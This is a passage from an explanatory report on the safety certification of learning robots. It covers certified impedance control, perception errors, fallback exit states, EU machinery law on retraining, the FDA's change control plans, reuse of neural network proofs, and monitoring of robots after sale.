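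A certificate can also depend on what the robot touches. Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm that behaves like a spring and damper, soft when it may touch someone and stiff when it has to be precise. Changing the stiffness during a movement can make the arm unstable. A 200 N/m spring stretched by 10 cm stores 1 joule. If the controller raises the stiffness to 800 N/m at that moment, the spring stores 4 joules, and the extra energy can make the arm swing.

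A known stability condition prevents this. If K is the stiffness, D the damping, m the inertia the arm should imitate and c a small constant, the controller must keep

D ≥ c·m and rate of change of (K + cD) ≤ 2cK.

The experiments use c = 0.05, which, with constant damping, lets the stiffness grow by at most 10 per cent per second. The learning algorithm chooses numbers that a formula converts into a K and D that always meet the condition. Every trial movement during training is therefore certified, much like movement on the constraint manifold in the previous section.

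On a real Franka arm with seven joints, the researchers compared certified and uncertified learning on one task, in which the arm had to hand a stationery organiser to a seated person while avoiding an obstacle. The certified policy completed the handover. For the uncertified one, they switched off the stability condition after the arm had passed the obstacle. The stiffness then grew without limit and the arm moved erratically, and they report unsafe behaviour, including collisions. The training score still improved, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

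Five more movements tested a different component, a governor that keeps the motors within their torque limits. It splits the required torque into a fixed part t₀ and a part t₁ that depends on stiffness and damping. It then commands t₀ + βt₁, where β is the largest value up to 1 that keeps the total within the limit. For example, if the limit is 43.5 Nm, t₀ is 20 Nm and t₁ is 40 Nm, then β is 0.59. The researchers halved the arm's normal limits in software to imitate a weaker robot.

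| Movement | Tracking error in three directions | Torque limit reached without governor | With governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 5 / 5 mm | No | No |
| 2 | 4 / 4 / 8 mm | Yes | No |
| 3 | 11 / 22 / 30 mm | No | No |
| 4 | 3 / 2 / 3 mm | Yes | No |
| 5 | 23 / 5 / 10 mm | Yes | No |

The arm reached its torque limits in three of five movements without the governor and in none with it. Kumar and Prakash don't report repeating either the handover or these movements. The governor's result follows largely from its formula, which keeps the torque within the limit as long as t₀ alone is within it. The comparison doesn't test the stability certificate, because the researchers varied only the governor.

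A more serious gap is in the certificate itself, which applies to movement in free space and, as the paper acknowledges, does not account for external contact. In a handover, the guarantee therefore ends when the person takes hold of the object, which is when a soft and stable arm matters most.

The paper also proves that the tracking error stays bounded when the model is somewhat wrong. However, the safety margins in that proof require K + cD to fall throughout the movement, and the stiffness the arm learned rises near the obstacle, so the theorem doesn't seem to cover the movements the researchers ran.

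### Seeing the person

In laboratory trials, external equipment often does sensing that a product would have to do itself. In the SPiDR trials, a motion-capture system gave the race car its position, and the obstacles never moved. A warehouse cart has to detect people with its own sensors, and it can follow its distance rule only as accurately as it measures distance.

Delay alone can make the rule fail. If the cart takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person, it travels 0.4 m at 2 m/s before it starts to brake, which is more than its 0.3 m margin. Missing a person entirely is worse, because the filter then calculates h from the next detected object and permits full speed. If a detector misses one person in 10,000 and the cart meets ten people an hour, it will miss someone every 1,000 hours, a thousand times more often than performance level d allows for hardware failures.

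The conventional answer is a certified safety sensor that measures the distance to any object. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) describes a new type that could supplement laser scanners. A cart with this kind of sensor doesn't need to recognise people if it stops for every object, but it then also stops for every pallet that sticks out into the aisle.

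A robot that treats people differently from objects needs a detector that can tell them apart. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interviewee from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, says the robot must recognise a person as a human, "not a stone pillar", before it can react properly. If the detector is a neural network, the certification problem moves from the controller to the detector.

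Developers can allow for a detector's errors if they measure them. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) sets the margin of a barrier filter from the filter's past prediction errors. In the simplest form of the underlying method, developers record 99 encounters, note how much the filter overestimated h in each, and use the 95th smallest error as an extra margin. In a new encounter of the same kind, the error will stay within that margin with at least 95 per cent probability. The paper also adjusts the margin to the situation, and reports far fewer collisions than with the methods it used for comparison. But a margin that holds in all but one encounter in a million takes about a million recorded encounters, so developers still bear the cost of testing.

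*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses the probability that a detector recognises an unsafe area from a given relative position to bound how often the robot gets through safely. Repeated looks help if their errors are independent. A detector that recognises a person 90 per cent of the time would then miss the same person three times in a row only once in 1,000 cases. But if a pallet hides the person, all three looks fail. The framework lets developers set aside a share of the permitted risk for situations where the detector cannot work, but they have to know how common those situations are.

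*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes an October 2026 trial in which a physical robot detected and tracked pedestrians, located itself and ran its safety filter entirely on its on-board computer. The planner that proposed its movements had no safety constraints, so avoiding people depended on the filter. The filter's barrier function was a trained network with five inputs: the pedestrian's position (two numbers), heading and speed, and the robot's own speed. It also relied on assumptions about how pedestrians move, so a certifier would need evidence for the network, the detector and those assumptions. The trial tested only whether the system operates under real perception, not how often it fails.

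### When the constraint misses the hazard

A robot can satisfy its constraint and still hurt someone. Suppose the cart's scanner measures d from the front bumper, and a worker loads a plank that sticks out 0.4 m past the bumper. The cart stops 0.3 m from a person, as required, and the plank hits them. The brakes, the scanner and the filter all worked correctly, so no proof about them would reveal that the constraint doesn't account for the load.

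An emergency switch-off can itself be a hazard for robots that have to balance, a problem raised in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier version of its Digit robot had an external safety controller and fell when communication with the controller failed, "creating new risks not previously accounted for".

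The company then added an onboard safety computer and a controlled stop, which brings the robot to rest before it loses power. It did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so its deployed Digits work behind physical barriers whenever their movement or balance poses a risk. The manufacturer gave this account when it was about to launch a successor, but it had little reason to invent the falls.

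The successor, Digit 5, is meant to work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot monitors its surroundings for people and moves away, stops or sits down, depending on the situation. Sitting down deals with the hazard of falling, for which neither SHIELD nor the humanoid filter of Muraccioli and colleagues has a rule. SHIELD keeps the G1's centre of mass 0.38 m from an obstacle, but the G1 is 1.32 m tall and can reach much further if it topples over.

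Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states, the conditions a robot should move into when it loses permission to act. For the cart, standing still with the brakes on may be enough. A humanoid probably needs several exit states, and each needs its own evidence. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), so its maker would have to show that the robot can sit down safely while holding that load, including when a person appears halfway through the lift.

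## What must be certified again after retraining?

Proofs, test hours and trials on a physical robot are all evidence about one set of weights. After retraining, the maker has to work out how much of that evidence still applies.

For a robot that learns, this repeated work may cost more than the first certification. Suppose the maker of the warehouse cart sells it for five years and retrains its network every quarter. That makes one original version and 19 updates. If certifying each update costs more than 1/19 of the first certification, or about 5 per cent, the updates cost more in total.

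Makers of conventional machines mostly avoided the problem. They used to approve their tools once, freeze them, certify the product and change as little as possible, according to van der Zwaan of Solid Sands, which sells tests for software tools. A robot maker can freeze a network too, but then gives up the improvements that made learning attractive. Intertek's *When Machines Learn* (2025), by an engineer at the testing company, describes updates as overlooked and raises the question of how makers can ensure that each version stays compliant.

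### Carts already sold and new carts

Under EU machinery law, it matters whether the new weights go into carts that customers already own or into new ones.

For carts in use, the key term is "substantial modification". The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that the old directive gave little guidance on it, so makers and national bodies had to judge for themselves. The European Union now defines the term in the Machinery Regulation. A change has to meet all of these conditions:

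- Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine's sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- As a result, the machine needs new protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

A company that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. Depending on the category, it must have the affected machine assessed again or do the assessment itself.

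Retraining that the maker planned from the start is therefore not a substantial modification. It still has to be safe, because the maker's protective measures must cover the machine's whole lifetime, which under the Regulation includes foreseen digital modifications. The Regulation does not specify how precisely a maker must describe an update in advance. A sentence in the manual stating that the software may change would presumably be too vague.

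The definition also seems to leave a gap. Suppose a warehouse operator retrains the network without the maker's involvement, and the cart now brakes later, which increases the risk. If reloading the old weights would solve the problem, the cart needs no new protective device, so on a literal reading the modification is not substantial. Importers and distributors face a stricter test, since they count as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect compliance.

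New carts have to comply when the maker sells them. If a notified body has examined the type, the maker must report every modification that may affect conformity, and the notified body must approve it as an addition to the existing certificate. The notified body repeats tests only where the changes require it. Four retrainings a year may therefore not require four full examinations, and the €100,000 a year calculated earlier may be too high. But an assessor who cannot tell what the new weights affect may well repeat every test. The certificate expires after five years at most, and a maker that has modified the type since the last review cannot use the simplified renewal procedure.

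Under the quality assurance route, the maker must report changes to its approved quality system but does not need separate approval for each product change. A maker could write its retraining method and acceptance tests into that system and release new weights under it, subject to periodic audits and unannounced visits. It would avoid repeated approvals but still have to produce evidence for each version. How notified bodies will treat such a system is unknown, since the Regulation does not apply until January 2027.

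Aviation authorities classify a change to a certified design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that matters for airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs closer scrutiny. In a change impact analysis, software developers trace the requirements, code and tests that a change affects, then verify those parts again. This works well if a programmer has rewritten one function. In a retrained network, every output may depend on weights that have changed, so developers can exclude very little from the new verification. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes adding oversight of retraining to the existing processes, but finds that practical guidance for the period after approval is still vague.

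### Approving updates in advance

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future updates together with the product. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
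- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The plan should also link each planned change to the part of the protocol that covers it. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. The guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, is not binding.

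At least one robotic device, Moon Surgical's Maestro, has such a plan. Its two motorised arms hold a camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. A trained model finds instruments in the camera image, and the robot follows the movement of one of them on the surgeon's command. The plan the FDA (2025) cleared that June permits two kinds of change. Moon Surgical may retrain the model on new data to detect known types of instrument more accurately, including those from more brands. The company may also add one new type, the cautery hook.

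Each new version must undergo the same tests as its predecessor and perform equivalently. Developers tested the existing model on videos kept apart from the training data, including some showing brands that the model had never seen. They required the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, not just the average, to meet the specification. A company employee installs each update, and users receive a release note and a new manual. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission.

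These permissions cover only changes to what the model recognises. The robot's limits on speed, acceleration and torque stay the same, as do the brakes that engage after a fault. Surgical Robotics Technology reported that Moon Surgical expects the plan to make new versions more efficient to build, test and release, but the clearance does not show that the company has released one. Not every new surgical robot has such a plan, and the FDA (2025) record for the da Vinci SP, cleared that December, lists none.

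A plan for the cart could permit new weights for the same network four times a year, with the same sensors, brakes and filter and a top speed of 2 m/s. It would list the acceptance tests and state when the maker must go back to the old weights. In the United States, the maker would have no regulator to submit the plan to. In the EU, the maker could describe the updates in its original risk assessment or build the plan into an approved quality system.

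### Three updates to the cart

Suppose the cart has a laser scanner and a certified filter that keeps it at a safe distance from people, whatever the network commands.

The simplest update changes only the weights. All the evidence for the filter remains valid, including the proof of its code, the measured braking distances and the scanner's certificate, because none of it depends on the network. The maker must redo the evidence about the network itself, mainly for hazards the filter has no rule for, such as taking a bend so fast that the load slides off. The maker should also check how often the filter overrides the new network. If hard stops rise from 5 to 50 a day, the brake pads may wear out between inspections and no longer deliver the 2 m/s² that the filter's formula assumes.

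Raising the top speed from 2 to 2.5 m/s affects more of the evidence. The formula for the safe distance remains valid at any speed from which the brakes deliver 2 m/s², but the maker measured the brakes only up to 2 m/s, and a stop from 2.5 m/s puts 56 per cent more energy into them. The required distance grows from 1.3 to 1.86 m, so the scanner has to detect people reliably at that range. The sideways force on the load in a bend also rises by 56 per cent. If the network's weights stay the same, a proof about its individual decisions still covers speeds up to 2 m/s, and the verifier only has to check the new range. But the maker would probably retrain the network for the higher speed, which would invalidate that proof too.

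If the maker replaces the laser scanner with a depth camera, the brake measurements remain valid, and so does the filter's algebra, which takes the distance d as given. The maker has to retest how accurately and quickly the cart measures d in every kind of lighting the operating domain allows. If the error grows from 5 to 15 cm, the margin has to grow from 0.3 to 0.4 m to give the same protection, and a cart 1.3 m from a person may drive at only 1.9 m/s. If a trained model extracts the distance from the images, that model now performs part of a safety function, and the maker may need a notified body where it did not need one before.

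### Starting from the old proof

When the maker does have to prove something about the network again, the verifier can reuse information from the earlier proof. A branch-and-bound proof records which cases the verifier had to split. Incremental verification uses that record to guide the proof for the new weights, so the verifier spends less time searching for useful splits. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this made verification 2.4 times faster on average than starting from scratch, and up to 43 times faster. On the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision warnings, the average speed-up was 3.8 times.

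The size of the change does not affect whether such a proof is valid, because the verifier recomputes every bound with the new weights. However, a larger change can reduce the speed-up. After light retraining, a neuron probably still has much the same function, so splitting on it still helps. If the maker trains again from random starting weights, the 40th neuron of the new network is unrelated to the 40th neuron of the old one, and the recorded splits on neurons are useless. Splits on the inputs, such as distance and speed, may still be useful.

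Another approach is to bound how much the new network's output can differ from the old one's. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes earlier work that does this for closely related networks. If the old network provably brakes the cart at 1.9 m/s² or more where 1.7 m/s² is enough, the proof also covers any new network whose command never differs from the old one's by more than 0.2 m/s².

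That tolerance allows only small changes to the weights. Suppose all inputs and neuron outputs lie between 0 and 1, and no weight is larger than 0.5. If only the 65 numbers in the output layer change, each by at most 0.001, the command changes by at most 0.065 m/s², and the old proof still holds. If all 4,417 weights change by that much, the same simple calculation gives an upper bound of about 5 m/s², because each layer amplifies the changes from the layer before. The true difference would usually be much smaller, but proving that takes a verifier more work. A maker that wants to reuse proofs therefore has a reason to freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layer.

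Some methods can reuse results only while the weights stay the same. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the verifier stores combinations of on/off neuron states that cannot occur, which made a series of related proofs up to 1.9 times faster. These combinations remain impossible if the maker narrows the range of inputs, for example by lowering the cart's top speed. If the maker raises the top speed, a combination that was impossible at 2 m/s may occur at 2.5 m/s, so the stored results may fail. Retraining changes the weights and so invalidates all the stored results.

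As with certified training, the savings are in computing time and do not shorten the brake tests or the notified body's review.

### Running the same tests again

Most makers will rely on regression tests, a fixed set of scenarios that every new version has to pass. For the cart, these could include every situation where an earlier version came too close to a person. Makers can run the old and new networks through the same scenarios to see where their behaviour differs, which is more informative than comparing two average scores.

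Passing a fixed set of test scenarios gives limited evidence about rare failures. By the 3/T rule, 10,000 independent scenarios without a failure support a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. A version that fails at exactly that rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the maker submitted 20 such versions over five years, the chance that at least one would pass is 64 per cent. The test also gets easier as developers train on the scenarios that earlier versions failed. A separate team can prevent this by keeping some scenarios hidden and replacing them regularly, but that adds to the cost of each update.

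### Proving every permitted version at once

A maker can avoid repeating a proof by covering all permitted versions in the first one. If θ stands for whatever training may change and Θ for the set of permitted values, the maker proves that

d ≥ v²/4 + 0.3 at all times, for every θ in Θ.

Suppose the cart is allowed to learn how much extra room to leave in each warehouse. Its filter enforces d ≥ v²/4 + m, and the cart can set m anywhere between 0.3 and 1 metre. Because m is never below 0.3, the original rule holds whatever the cart learns. If m rises while the cart is close to a person, it may briefly violate the stricter rule, but it then brakes fully and still satisfies the original one.

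The same reasoning can cover a whole network. In the cart's version of the constraint manifold, a formula turns every network output z between 0 and 1 into a safe command. The maker can then change all 4,417 weights without affecting the proof, as long as the software keeps z in that range and the assumptions about brakes and sensors still hold. Without such a formula, the verifier would have to treat every weight as another uncertain input, and its bounds would soon become useless, judging by the 5 m/s² above.

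If the maker has checked a limit only on the old policy, they must check it again after any change to the policy. Showing that the old network causes at most 0.01 contacts per mission puts no limit on contacts by the new one, however similar the training. For the cart with two driving styles, lowering the penalty for a contact from 1.13 to 1.11 points raises the number of contacts from none to 0.05 per mission. Constrained policy optimisation gives a bound for the next policy, but it is far too loose to be useful for the cart.

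### Learning after sale

The difference between the two kinds of evidence matters most for a robot that keeps learning in use, because nobody can test each version before it runs. If 100 carts update their weights every night, they produce 36,500 networks a year. A type certificate describes a design that the maker's products share, but these carts would soon share little besides their hardware and filter.

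EU machinery law allows such learning as long as it cannot lead to hazardous situations. The simplest way to comply is to keep the safety functions fixed and let the robot learn only within a set that the maker has already proved safe, such as the permitted values of m.

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them at the first assessment. The European Union did not include Article 43 among the provisions that the coming requirements for machinery must reflect. This may not matter much, since the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the manufacturer planned. In US aviation, the FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI. It calls for additional monitoring in operation and continued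 safety evaluation for learning AI, as *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* explains.

### What monitoring can catch

Monitoring after sale can reveal problems that no test before sale would have found. A maker can compare the inputs and outputs of its carts with those recorded during development and investigate when they begin to differ, for instance because a customer has changed its floor or shelving. The coming machinery requirements for high-risk AI will also make this monitoring mandatory for some robots.

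The main objection is that monitoring detects harm only after it has happened. Suppose the maker installs a faulty version in 100 carts that run day and night, and each cart fails dangerously once every 10,000 operating hours on average, a rate 100 times the limit for performance level d. Together the carts run 2,400 hours a day, so the first dangerous failure would occur after about four days on average. The maker would learn of the fault quickly, but only because a cart had endangered someone.

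A staged release exposes fewer people but also yields less evidence. If the maker first runs the faulty version in five carts for a week, it collects 840 hours of operating data, and there is a 92 per cent chance that no failure will occur in that time.

Makers can improve on this by monitoring early signs of trouble, such as how often the filter corrects a cart, instead of accidents. If the filter normally corrects each cart twice an hour and a new version raises this to six times, the difference will be clear across 100 carts within an hour, probably before anyone gets hurt. The maker can then restore the old weights. But this works only for hazards that the robot's sensors register. With the plank that sticks out past the bumper, the log would show a normal stop at 0.3 m, and the maker would learn of the injury only when somebody reported it.
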